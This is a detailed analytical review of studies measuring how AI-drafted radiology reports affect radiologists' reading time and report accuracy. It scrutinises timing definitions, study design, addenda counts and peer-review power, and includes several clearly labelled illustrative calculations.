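
In reader studies, AI drafts cut the average time per case by 8% to more than 70%, though some radiologists became slower. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers timed and what they compared the drafts with. Few of the studies show whether radiologists saved time on writing the report or on examining the images. Spending less time on the images would let more errors through.

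### What the clock measures

Researchers measure time in at least four ways. Writing time runs from the first keystroke of a report to the last. Documentation time, which Huang and colleagues used at Northwestern, covers work on the report in the reporting program. Reading time starts when the radiologist opens the image. Shin and colleagues ended it at transcription, while others end it at signing. Turnaround time also includes the wait before anyone opens the image.

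Suppose a radiologist without a draft looks at an X-ray for 15 seconds, types for 25 and rereads the text for 5. With a draft, the same radiologist looks for 15 seconds, checks the text for 10 and edits it for 5. Either way, the X-ray has waited an hour. With these invented figures, the four clocks give very different results:

| Measure | Without a draft | With a draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
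| Writing time | 25 s | 5 s | 80% |
| Documentation time (report opened after looking) | 30 s | 15 s | 50% |
| Reading time (to signing) | 45 s | 30 s | 33% |
| Turnaround time | 60 min 45 s | 60 min 30 s | 0.4% |

Writing time would be zero if the radiologist signed the draft unchanged, however long the check took. Turnaround time could fall much further than in the table if a whole department read faster and the queue shrank.

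*Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that few studies reported times and that they defined them too inconsistently for the results to be combined. Those results ranged from a 61% saving (170 to 66 seconds) to a 16% increase (4.03 to 4.66 minutes). In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience averaged 86 seconds per report without AI and 56 seconds with it. Eighty-six seconds is very short for reading a brain tumor MRI from scratch, so the recorded times may cover mainly the writing of the report.

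### Looking, composing and verifying

The time a radiologist spends on a case has up to three parts: looking at the images, composing the report and, if there is a draft, verifying it. A draft removes most of the composing, leaving some editing, and adds the verifying:

> time saved = (composing − editing) − verifying + reduction in looking

An AI draft can save at most the time the radiologist used to spend composing the report, unless the radiologist also spends less time looking at the images.

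The most time a draft can save depends on how the radiologist enters text. A 30-word report takes 12 seconds to dictate at 150 words a minute, but 45 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Reading 30 words takes about 8 seconds, not counting the time spent comparing them with the image. A draft could therefore save about 37 seconds for a radiologist who types, but only about 4 seconds for one who dictates, unless that radiologist also spends less time looking at the image.

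Samir Abboud, one of the radiologists who studied Northwestern's system, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the radiologist forms conclusions about the patient first and then looks over the draft. Used this way, a draft would not change how the radiologist reads the images, so all the time saved would have to come from writing the report.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, the eye-tracking study described earlier, is unusual in that it measured looking time separately. Its readers reported on the same X-rays first in free text, then with an empty template, and finally with an AI-filled one. The eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each half of the screen. The table gives average seconds per X-ray.

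| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: total time | 114.0 | 51.0 | 31.1 |
| Novices: on the X-ray | 38.4 | 25.5 | 12.9 |
| Novices: on the report | 19.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| More experienced: total time | 62.2 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| More experienced: on the X-ray | 11.9 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| More experienced: on the report | 14.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

(The two halves of the screen account for less than the total, perhaps because readers looked at the keyboard or the tracker lost their gaze.)

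Across all eight readers, the average time fell from 88 seconds with free text to 37 with the empty template and 25 with the AI-filled one. The empty template alone accounted for about four-fifths of the saving. A study that compared the AI-filled template only with free text would have reported a 72% saving, but the saving over the empty template was 33%. Since many radiologists already start from a template, 33% is closer to what a hospital could expect.

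AI saved the more experienced readers only 4.8 seconds over the empty template, which could be due to chance, and they spent no less time on the X-ray. The novices halved their time on the X-ray, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the time AI saved them. With four readers in each group, the differences in gaze between the two templates weren't statistically significant.

The novices also became more accurate with AI, so looking less did them no measurable harm. But the template covered only the heart, congestion, effusions, opacities and atelectasis, so overlooking a pneumothorax or a broken rib did not lower a reader's score. With either template, readers tended to look less at the tops of the lungs, where they would have found a nodule like the one missing from the invented draft in the first section. The fixed order of the sessions may also have exaggerated the AI's benefit, because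 readers were seeing each X-ray for the third time when they used it.

### A 42% saving with full drafts

Hong's group tested full drafts in a March 2025 *Radiology* study. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists reported 758 public chest X-rays without AI, then again in a second session with drafts from AIRead. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Two thoracic radiologists graded the reports, and the median scores for agreement and quality were the same in both sessions, though the lower scores improved slightly.

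The researchers checked the findings in 258 of the X-rays. With drafts, the readers' sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for widening of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* also reports gains for consolidation (56.8% to 74.7%) and lung opacity (28.8% to 51.3%).

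For nodules, however, sensitivity was lower with AI (80%) than for unaided radiologists (86.7%). The article attributes the 80% to AI-assisted reporting in one place and to the software itself in another. If the figure is for assisted radiologists, the drafts may have led them to miss nodules or to call them something else. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reproduces an X-ray on which three of the five readers had reported a nodule without AI. The AI draft mentioned "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications," which are usually harmless scars of an old infection. With the draft, four of the five used that term, and only one still reported a nodule. The example shows that a draft's wording can replace a reader's own interpretation, though this draft may well have been right.

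The readers' sensitivity and specificity also varied less with drafts. Sensitivity ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the least sensitive reader gained at least 16.9 percentage points. Specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them, so the most specific reader lost at least six points and reported more false findings. Readers who converge on the same draft will probably also share more of its errors, which would make a second opinion from a colleague who has seen that draft less useful.

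One reader, who was skeptical of the drafts throughout, became slower. The average saving across all five readers was 14.4 seconds, so the other four must have saved more than 18 seconds on average. The skeptic may have examined the images as before and also checked the full draft, while the others examined the images or checked the draft less thoroughly. The skeptic's accuracy would help show whether the extra time caught more errors than the quicker reviews did.

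The sessions also left out work that radiologists do in practice. In an editorial, Paul Babyn and Scott Adams pointed out that the model considered a single X-ray, without earlier ones or the clinical context. A radiologist with access to earlier X-rays would have to compare them with the new one and write up any change, and this kind of draft would not speed up either task.

Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* that the corresponding author worked for the model's developer. Their review of 21 studies, mostly of image-analysis tools, found that time savings were concentrated in normal examinations. Shin and colleagues and Sridharan and colleagues reported the same pattern.

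### When approval becomes more common

Hong's group published a second study in September 2025. It appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* and is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which five radiologists reviewed 756 drafts and approved more of them unedited over time. The drafts came from KARA-CXR and contained findings but no impression. Radiology Business reports that the average time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) attributes this reduction to the drafts. But the radiologists apparently had drafts at both points, so the figures measure how much faster they became with practice rather than how much time a draft saves.

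Practice could also have inflated the saving in the *Radiology* study, where the session with drafts came second. An improvement of 6.5 seconds, as in the later study, would account for 45% of the 14.4 seconds saved. The two studies used related models, nearly the same number of X-rays, and the same number of readers and graders. They may share data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

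The share of drafts that the radiologists approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They approved 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. At those rates, easier cases could explain the rise only if the share of normal X-rays had grown by about 34 percentage points. More likely, the radiologists changed how they judged the drafts. The researchers caution that this "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports."

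The rise could reflect earned trust or growing complacency. Radiologists who have learned that the drafts are usually sound might stop rewording correct ones, which saves time without harming patients. Complacent radiologists would also approve more drafts that contain errors. If 70% of the drafts are correct, the invented approval rates in the next table produce exactly the rise Hong's group observed.

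| Approved without edits | Start | End, with earned trust | End, with complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 72% | 80% | 72% |
| Drafts with an error | 14% | 14% | 33% |
| All drafts | 54.6% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

At the start, the radiologists would approve 42 drafts with an error for every 1,000 they read. That number would stay at 42 if their trust was earned but rise to 98 if they became complacent. To find out which happened, researchers would need to have an independent panel identify the wrong drafts and show each reader the cases in a different random order, because the later drafts might otherwise contain subtler errors. Reading times would also help, since a radiologist who is still checking should slow down when a draft is wrong.

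### Suggestions while the radiologist types

Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested a tool that works more like autocomplete. Their model, RaDialog, first proposes a list of findings, which the radiologist can adjust. As the radiologist types, the model suggests the next words in gray whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and the radiologist presses Tab to accept them or types over them.

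Three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays with and without the tool. Assisted and unassisted readings were equally likely to come first, which avoids the main weakness of Hong's *Radiology* study.

| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Writing time without AI | Writing time with AI | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 72.0 s | 52.4 s | −27% | < 0.001 |
| 2 | 66% | 142.6 s | 126.7 s | −11% | 0.07 |
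| 3 | 41% | 133.9 s | 146.5 s | +9% | 0.32 |
| All | 59% | 114.3 s | 105.4 s | −8% | 0.08 |

Only the first radiologist was significantly faster. The third rejected most of the suggestions, and reading rejected suggestions still takes time. Pellegrini and colleagues infer that accepting more suggestions makes reporting more efficient. Three people are too few to establish this, and a radiologist who writes like the model would accept more suggestions and finish sooner.

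Even the 8% may overstate the time saved. The study measured time from the first keystroke to the last, so it probably missed the time radiologists spent reviewing the proposed findings before typing. Without AI, they wrote free text with no templates or stored phrases, and Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that the savings could differ where radiologists have them.

They also report that AI cut writing time by 18% for reports that had taken longer to write without it, and increased it by 13% for those that had been quicker, though that increase could be due to chance. They take this as a sign that the tool helps most with complex cases. But they sorted the reports by the same unassisted times they used as the baseline. A report that took unusually long because of an interruption would probably go faster the second time with or without AI, and an unusually quick one would go slower. Sorting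 by the number of findings avoids this problem. The largest saving (about 23%) was then for X-rays with a single finding, which doesn't fit their interpretation.

Nobody checked the reports for errors against the images. Instead, a program extracted the main findings and scored how closely they matched those in the original hospital reports, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.40 without AI and 0.37 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI, the wording was slightly closer to that of the original reports. The AI-assisted reports could still have been slightly less accurate, even though their wording was more conventional.

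All three radiologists gave the tool 4 or 5 out of 5 for improving their writing speed, including the one whose average time rose. Radiologists' impressions of time saved are therefore a poor substitute for measured times.

### Reading the same CT scan twice

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving for an NVIDIA model that drafts chest and abdominal CT reports. Two radiologists with more than ten years' experience each reviewed ten scans. Their self-reported average time to interpret a scan and prepare the report fell from 26.25 minutes without AI to 13.13 minutes with it.

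Each radiologist first interpreted a scan without AI, then, after a short distraction, reviewed the same scan with the model's reasoning and draft report. The 13 minutes therefore measure how long it takes to verify and edit a draft about a scan the radiologist has already interpreted. A second reading without AI would probably also have been quicker than the first, so the experiment needed that comparison to isolate the effect of the draft.

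The questionnaire has the same problem. In 19 of 20 responses, the radiologists strongly agreed that AI had helped them decide faster, although they had already decided without it. They also almost always strongly agreed that the AI had not biased them toward wrong conclusions, but people can't reliably judge their own bias. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reading order may have influenced the results, and that accuracy needs separate evaluation.

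Time savings have generally been larger when radiologists read cases without AI and then reread the same cases with it. Savings in studies with this design were 42% in Hong's *Radiology* study, 50% with NV-Reason-CT and 73% in Sridharan and colleagues' hospital study, where the median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. The RaDialog study, which balanced the order, found savings of 8%. In two experiments where readers saw each case only once, savings were 18% for the residents studied by Bai and colleagues and 24% for the CT readers in Acosta's experiment. The smaller figures are safer to rely on, although the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to order.

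### When verification uses up the time saved

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports on how well patients were following their treatment. The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, but reported no significant time savings. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox," because physicians who remain responsible for a report must verify all of it, however accurate the AI is.

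The evidence for this explanation is weak. Zhang and colleagues asked the physicians to rate the time saved from 1 to 10 but did not time the reviews. A rating of 5 meant no change from writing the report themselves, and the average was 4.79. The physicians' individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The RaDialog study shows how unreliable such impressions can be. Also, nobody measured how completely the physicians checked the text.

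The result still shows why the amount of editing is a poor measure of effort. A physician who changes one sentence in twelve may have had to check the other eleven. Zhang and colleagues also made checking unusually easy by placing a chart of the patient's data beside the text it supported, whereas a radiologist has to find the evidence for each sentence in the image.

An AI tool that drafts text quickly doesn't necessarily save time, because checking a draft can take longer than writing one, even when the text is short. Huang, Zhu and Ni's review describes a study in which radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit AI-drafted impressions, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed about twice as many words. In a brain MRI study in the same review, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds.

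### Measuring speed and accuracy together

Two groups of radiologists can save the same amount of time while checking drafts very differently. Suppose radiologists take 34 seconds per X-ray without drafts, and one draft in ten contains an error. Both figures are invented, but 34 seconds is close to the time in Hong's *Radiology* study.

| | Careful reviewers | Uncritical reviewers |
|---|---|---|
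| Time when the draft is correct | 18 s | 20 s |
| Time when the draft has an error | 38 s | 20 s |
| Average time | 20 s | 20 s |
| Draft errors that survive review | 20% | 70% |

Careful and uncritical reviewers both save an average of 14 seconds per X-ray, or 3.9 hours per 1,000. The careful reviewers leave 20 draft errors in those 1,000 reports, compared with 70 for the uncritical ones. Careful reviewers take longer on wrong drafts than they would with no draft, but the extra time is worthwhile. Averaging the time saved over all cases obscures both this slowdown and the difference in errors.

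A reader study has to report time and accuracy on the same cases, separately for correct and incorrect drafts. Both measures are needed because a radiologist can study a false finding at length and still accept it, or catch it only after spending all the time the draft would have saved. Results should also be reported for each reader, since at least one reader in each of Hong's and Pellegrini's studies became slower, which the averages don't show.

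AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a partial version of this design. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with diagnostic advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate AI setup. Comparing the setups shows how readers respond to less accurate advice. Even a less accurate setup is right about some cases, so researchers still need to separate the cases by whether the advice was correct.

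It would also be useful to test radiologists without drafts, giving them a template and the same 20 seconds per X-ray. If they were as accurate as the radiologists with drafts, the drafts would only have given radiologists a reason to read faster.

In the *Radiology* study, Hong's group timed the readings of all 758 X-rays and checked the findings in 258, so they may already have most of the data needed to compare reading times for correct and incorrect AIRead drafts. For those 258 X-rays, the comparison would show whether the four faster readers slowed down when the draft was wrong, and whether the skeptic used the extra time to catch errors that the others signed off on.

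## Time and quality in hospital use

When radiologists at Northwestern Medicine used AI drafts for X-rays, their average time per report fell by 15.5%, though one radiologist accounted for most of the hours saved. Peer review and the number of later corrections showed no change in accuracy, but both checks could have missed a substantial rise in errors. Aidoc has since announced that radiologists using its drafts made fewer serious errors, though the cause of the difference is harder to establish.

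### X-rays at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues compared two sets of 11,980 X-rays reported by the same 22 radiologists. The radiologists reported one set with AI drafts, between November 2023 and April 2024, and the other without, just before they began using them. Chest X-rays made up 82% of each set, and the researchers excluded any case a trainee had worked on. The average reporting time fell from 189.2 seconds without drafts to 159.8 seconds with them. This saving of 29.4 seconds had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds.

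Huang and colleagues call this documentation time, but according to their supplement, timing started when the radiologist first opened the study. The measure therefore includes time spent looking at the images, and the radiologists may have saved time on looking, writing or both. Before the drafts were introduced, they had dictated into their own templates, so the comparison is fairer than one with typed free text.

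Results from a control group make it unlikely that the whole department got faster. Radiologists who didn't use drafts averaged 184 seconds per X-ray before the system went live and 194 seconds afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

Radiologists may have used drafts for easier X-rays, and the control group can't rule this out as an explanation for the shorter times. The comparison set contained consecutive X-rays, but the draft set contained only those for which the radiologist had selected the AI template. Suppose half of a radiologist's X-rays are simple and take 100 seconds each, and the other half are complex and take 200. If the radiologist used drafts only for the simple ones, the average would appear to fall from 150 to 100 seconds even if the drafts saved no time.

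The two sets had a similar mix of body parts, and times dropped for a wide range of abnormalities, so such extreme selection is unlikely. But two chest X-rays with the same abnormality can differ widely in difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the study wasn't randomized and that further experiments are needed.

### Why 29 seconds per X-ray came to only 63 hours

The paper reports a saving of just over 63 hours, but multiplying 29.4 seconds by 11,980 X-rays gives 98 hours. It also reports that the drafts reduced the work from roughly 79 radiologist shifts to 67, a difference of 12 shifts, or 96 hours if each shift lasts eight hours. The supplement's figures for each radiologist explain most of the discrepancy. Multiplying each radiologist's average saving by the number of X-rays they read with drafts, and adding the results, gives 61 hours.

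| | X-rays with drafts | Average change per X-ray | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 2,993 | −58.7 s | 48.8 |
| 14 others who were faster with drafts | 6,781 | −10.4 s | 19.5 |
| 7 who were slower with drafts | 2,206 | +11.2 s | −6.8 |
| All 22 | 11,980 | −18.5 s | 61.5 |

The average X-ray therefore took 18.5 seconds less. The higher figure of 29.4 seconds comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between radiologists and gives chest and other X-rays equal weight. It is close to the plain average of the 22 radiologists' individual savings, which is 28.5 seconds. A few radiologists who read very few X-rays raised that average. One of them went from 898 seconds per X-ray to 707, based on only 29 X-rays with drafts. A mean of 15 minutes per X-ray suggests that the clock kept running during interruptions.

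Both averages are legitimate, but a hospital that wants to know how many hours it would gain should use the one per X-ray. The shift figures appear to come from the average across radiologists. The per-X-ray average, and therefore the total hours saved, depends heavily on the radiologist in the first row, who accounts for 79% of the net saving. Without that radiologist, the average falls to about five seconds. Huang and colleagues showed that the average across radiologists doesn't depend on any one of them by repeating their analysis 22 times, leaving out a different radiologist each time. The saving was always statistically significant.

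Together, two of the three heaviest users read 5,194 X-rays with AI drafts but saved less than three seconds on each. They kept selecting the drafts anyway, perhaps because they found the work less tiring or thought their reports were better.

Time on a report rose by about 1.2 seconds for each word the radiologist changed. It wasn't associated with the radiologist's years of experience or with how much the clinical content changed, as scored by an automated measure. The share of a radiologist's earlier cases that had involved a resident also made no detectable difference, so practice in correcting residents may not make radiologists faster at correcting AI.

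None of the 22 radiologists halved their average time per report. The largest reduction was 47%, based on 60 X-rays. Northwestern University's publicity, *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025), nonetheless has a section headed "It doubled our efficiency," which would mean halving the time per report.

### How much of the draft radiologists changed

Northwestern University also describes the drafts as "95 percent complete." Huang and colleagues instead measured the word error rate, which is the number of words added, deleted or replaced divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays, or about 19 changes in a 60-word draft, and 0.63 for other X-rays. A quarter of the chest drafts had a rate of 0.16 or less, which is at most ten changes in 60 words.

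Like other counts of edits, this rate doesn't show how accurate the draft was. Correcting "left" to "right" in a 60-word draft gives a rate of under 0.02, and signing the draft without the correction gives zero.

Some of the edits reproduced in the supplement are clearly medical. One radiologist changed the description of pulmonary edema from "has improved" to "is unchanged." Another, reporting on a lung transplant candidate, added a new nodular opacity in the right middle lobe that the draft hadn't mentioned, so reviewers at Northwestern caught at least some omissions.

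### CT at Northwestern

Northwestern later extended drafting to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) previews a conference presentation by Jonathan Huang covering 52,230 scans, of which 41.3% were of the brain, 35.5% of the abdomen and pelvis, and 21.5% of the chest. The researchers compared draft-assisted scans from January to April 2025 with a random sample that the same radiologists had read shortly before without drafts.

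Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time, which implies that reports took about 24 minutes without them. The reduction is close to the 24% in Acosta and colleagues' small CT experiment.

A draft can save more dictation on a CT scan than on an X-ray because CT reports are much longer. But a CT scan also has hundreds of images to search, and a radiologist could save minutes by skipping some of that search. As with X-rays, radiologists chose when to use a draft, and they may have preferred to start from scratch on very complicated scans. The 5.7 minutes may also be an average across radiologists, in which case multiplying it by the number of scans would not give the total hours saved.

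The researchers found no difference in the rate of addenda, which are notes that correct or add to a signed report. The preview does not mention peer review.

### What addenda can detect

Huang and colleagues used the same measure for X-rays. They counted addenda that corrected reporting errors and found 16 among the 11,980 reports written without drafts and 17 among the 11,980 written with them. They took this to suggest that quality hadn't changed.

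A report gets an addendum only if someone notices the error, decides that it matters and asks for a correction. This might happen when a surgeon can't find the fracture described in the report, or when the next radiologist compares a new X-ray with the old one. A missed nodule may go unnoticed for years, or never be noticed. A false finding of pneumonia may lead to antibiotics, after which everyone assumes the treatment worked.

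Addenda record a small share of errors. In the MAIRA-X study, graders found critical errors in 3.0% of radiologists' own reports. At that rate, about 360 of 11,980 reports would contain critical errors, and 16 addenda would account for fewer than one in 20 of those. At the senior radiologists' stricter consensus rate of 1.2%, about 144 reports would contain critical errors, and the addenda would account for one in nine.

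These counts are so small that chance could hide a large change. Counts of 16 and 17 are compatible with anything from about half as many addenda with drafts to twice as many. If drafts had caused 200 additional serious errors and people had noticed 5% of them, the hospital would expect about ten more addenda, but the difference between 16 and 26 would still not be statistically significant.

Drafts might even reduce the number of addenda while making reports worse. If the model misses a faint nodule on one X-ray, it may well miss it on the same patient's next X-ray too. A radiologist working from the second draft would be less likely to find the nodule and correct the earlier report with an addendum.

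### What peer review can detect

In peer review, other radiologists deliberately look for errors. Huang and colleagues selected 800 reports, split equally between chest and other X-rays. Half of the reports had been written with drafts. Four radiologists graded the chest reports and four others graded the rest. They didn't know which reports had started as drafts, and none graded their own. They had access to earlier X-rays of the same area and were instructed to interpret the images independently before judging the report, which should make omissions easier to spot.

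The graders used a four-point scale for clinical accuracy. A report received a 4 if it handled every finding appropriately and a 3 if only noncritical findings were wrong. A finding was critical if an error in it would change the patient's immediate care. Accuracy did not differ significantly between reports written with and without drafts (*p* = 0.41), and neither did how often graders identified omissions or extraneous content.

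Ratings of the reports' wording also did not differ significantly overall, but graders rated the text of chest reports higher when radiologists had used drafts (*p* = 0.02). A model trained on millions of finished reports should be good at writing tidy prose.

The sample was too small to exclude a change in serious errors that would matter to patients. Suppose 4% of reports in each group have a clinically significant error. With 400 reports per group, the 95% margin on the difference is:

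> 1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.027

If graders found significant errors in 4% of reports in both groups, the true rate with drafts could still be up to 2.7 percentage points higher or lower than the rate without them. An increase that large would mean 270 more reports with a significant error per 10,000. Huang and colleagues planned the sample to detect differences in average ratings, which takes fewer reports than detecting a change in rare errors. If they had graded all 23,960 reports, the margin would still have been about half a percentage point.

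The choice of which reports to grade also made it harder to detect harm from hurried reading. The graded reports came in equal numbers from ten of the 22 radiologists. Four of those ten were slower with drafts, and on average the ten saved only about 7.5 seconds per X-ray. The radiologist who accounted for most of the hours saved would have contributed about 22 of the 200 chest reports written with drafts.

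Dictating less seems unlikely to explain all of that radiologist's 58.7-second saving. At 150 words a minute, a person would dictate about 147 words in that time, and all five chest reports in the supplement are shorter than that. Checking the draft also takes time. Some of the saving may have come from fewer pauses or fewer speech-recognition mistakes to fix, but the radiologist may also have spent less time on the images. Grading a few hundred of this radiologist's reports would be a better test of whether speed harmed accuracy than grading the same number from radiologists who hardly sped up.

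Graders miss errors as well. They all gave the same accuracy score for only 61.4% of the reports. If they overlooked errors equally often in both groups, any difference between the groups would look smaller than it was. A more serious problem arises if drafts change the *type* of error. Suppose that graders notice 80% of false findings but only 40% of omissions, and that 4% of reports have an error with or without drafts:

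| | False findings | Omissions | True error rate | Rate graders would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without drafts | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| With drafts | 1% | 3% | 4% | 2.0% |

Peer review would show a 17% reduction in errors when no such reduction had occurred. These figures are invented, but drafts could well shift errors toward omissions, because omissions are harder to catch than false findings.

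### Drafts that denied a pneumothorax

From February to April 2024, Northwestern also ran a program that searched the draft reports for 97,651 X-rays for any unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The program recorded its results without alerting anyone.

The signed reports described 33 such cases in which a radiologist had notified the clinical team. The program had flagged 24 of them (73%). The other nine were mostly small or uncertain, and their drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

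The model left out urgent findings in these nine cases, but they don't show how often such omissions survive review. The list of 33 came from signed reports, so it includes only cases that a radiologist reported. If a draft wrongly reported no pneumothorax and the radiologist signed it without noticing, the case would not be on the list. Most of Northwestern's radiologists also had no access to the drafts at the time, so radiologists probably never saw many of the nine drafts.

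The program also showed how a draft could prevent a human error. An emergency department discharged one patient with a large pneumothorax that a preliminary interpretation had missed, and called the patient back six hours later after an attending reviewed the X-ray. Another patient's care team noticed a pneumothorax only after the patient's oxygen level fell sharply, 11 hours after the X-ray. The program typically flagged a pneumothorax within half a minute of the X-ray. Signed reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of its 78 flagged cases. The other 22 were either false findings or pneumothoraces that the radiologist had missed.

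### Aidoc's First Read

Aidoc announced the most favorable hospital-scale accuracy results on November 30, 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), subspecialist radiologists graded more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had been written with First Read, Aidoc's investigational drafting tool. Aidoc calls the study preliminary.

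| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: graders agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: graders agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The rate of important discrepancies was 45% lower on CT and 31% lower on chest X-rays, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 20,000 reports were split evenly into four groups (an assumption), the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points on the CT difference of 2.0 points, and 0.8 points on the X-ray difference of 1.5 points. The margins would be wider if a few radiologists accounted for many of the errors.

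The graders used a scale adapted from RADPEER. In the standard version, which Lim and colleagues reproduce, 3b is the worst grade, and 2b is for misses that are understandable but likely to be clinically significant. If Aidoc kept this structure, its rates of important discrepancies combine the two grades, so they include errors that the graders considered understandable.

The graders recorded very few minor disagreements. On CT without First Read, they disagreed with 5.5% of reports and judged the disagreement important in 4.4%, or four-fifths of the reports they disagreed with. In the MAIRA-X study, 15.4% of the radiologists' own reports needed some correction, but only 3.0% had a critical error. Aidoc's graders may have ignored small faults or counted more kinds of fault as important. Either would affect reports both with and without First Read, so it wouldn't by itself explain the difference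 between the two groups.

How much of that difference is due to First Read depends on how cases were chosen to get a draft. If a computer chose the cases at random, the lower rate is strong evidence that the drafts helped. If each radiologist decided case by case, the First Read group may have had easier scans. If only some hospitals or radiologists used the tool, the comparison would partly measure differences in how well radiologists read scans.

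Suppose First Read has no effect, and important discrepancies occur in 1% of easy CT scans and 7% of hard ones (both rates are invented). To give the announced rates of 4.4% without First Read and 2.4% with it, hard scans would have to make up 57% of the first group and only 23% of the second. That is a big imbalance, so mild cherry-picking could explain part of the reduction but not all of it.

The Janus-Pro-CXR trial by Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing reports on the same patients. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), an earlier account of that trial, reports that at least three of the graders preferred the model's unedited report to the radiologist's for 30% of X-rays. The figure was 52.7% when a resident had edited the AI's draft, so the residents evidently improved the drafts.

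### The survival rate behind a lower total

Even if First Read caused the entire reduction, its users could be catching most of the draft errors or very few. Suppose radiologists introduce an important error into 0.5% of correct drafts. If 10% of the CT drafts had an important error, the earlier formula for signed errors, applied to whole reports, implies that about 20% of those errors would have to survive review to produce the announced rate of 2.4%. If only 3% of the drafts had one, 64% would have to survive.

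In the first situation, radiologists already remove four out of five errors, so the company should concentrate on improving the model. In the second, the model is more accurate than the unaided radiologists, but most of its errors reach the patient's record, so the hospital could gain more by changing how radiologists review the drafts.

Northwestern has much of what it would need to estimate how often errors in its AI drafts survive radiologist review. Its database stores every original draft, and graders who gave an accuracy score below 4 had to select their reasons and write a short explanation, such as "Pneumothorax is on the right, not left." For each error the graders found in a report written with a draft, someone could check whether the draft contained it or the radiologist introduced it.

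The researchers would also have to grade the 400 original drafts, because errors that radiologists corrected don't appear in the signed reports. If 4% of the signed reports had a significant error, there would be only about 16 to trace, too few to estimate separate survival rates for false findings, misplaced findings and omissions. But the researchers could still tell whether most of the significant errors in signed reports came from the AI or from the radiologist.

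### Hours saved per added error

If drafts save time but increase errors, a hospital can compare the two by calculating how many hours it gains for each additional error:

> hours saved per added error = (seconds saved per report / 3,600) / increase in error rate

AI drafts that save 29.4 seconds per X-ray would save 82 hours over 10,000 X-rays. If the share of reports with a significant error also rose by half a percentage point, 50 more reports would have such an error, or one for every 1.6 hours saved. The half-point rise is hypothetical, and the next table applies it to the other estimates of time saved.

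| Estimate | Saving per report | Hours saved per 10,000 reports | Hours saved per added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, published average | 29.4 s | 82 | 1.6 |
| X-rays, total time divided by number of X-rays | 18.5 s | 51 | 1.0 |
| X-rays, without the radiologist who saved most | 5.1 s | 14 | 0.3 |
| CT, published average | 5.7 min | 950 | 19 |

AI drafting seems to offer a much better trade-off between time saved and errors on CT, but only if the rise in errors is the same. A CT scan contains much more that a radiologist could overlook, and the number of addenda is too crude a measure to rule out a larger rise.

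Saving an hour or two of work for each additional significant error could be worthwhile if the hospital used the time well, though few radiologists would knowingly accept that exchange. In 82 hours, a second radiologist could read about 1,550 of the 10,000 X-rays from scratch, at the original 189 seconds each. If 4.5% of the signed reports had a significant error, those 1,550 would contain about 70. The second radiologist would have to catch 50 of them, or just over 70%, to offset the added errors. Choosing the riskiest X-rays for the second reading would make this easier. If the AI drafts saved only five seconds per X-ray, there would be time to reread fewer than 300, which would contain about a dozen significant errors.

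Northwestern's results don't establish whether there is a trade-off between time and errors. With a margin of 2.7 percentage points, drafts could be adding an error for every 18 minutes they save, or both saving time and preventing errors.

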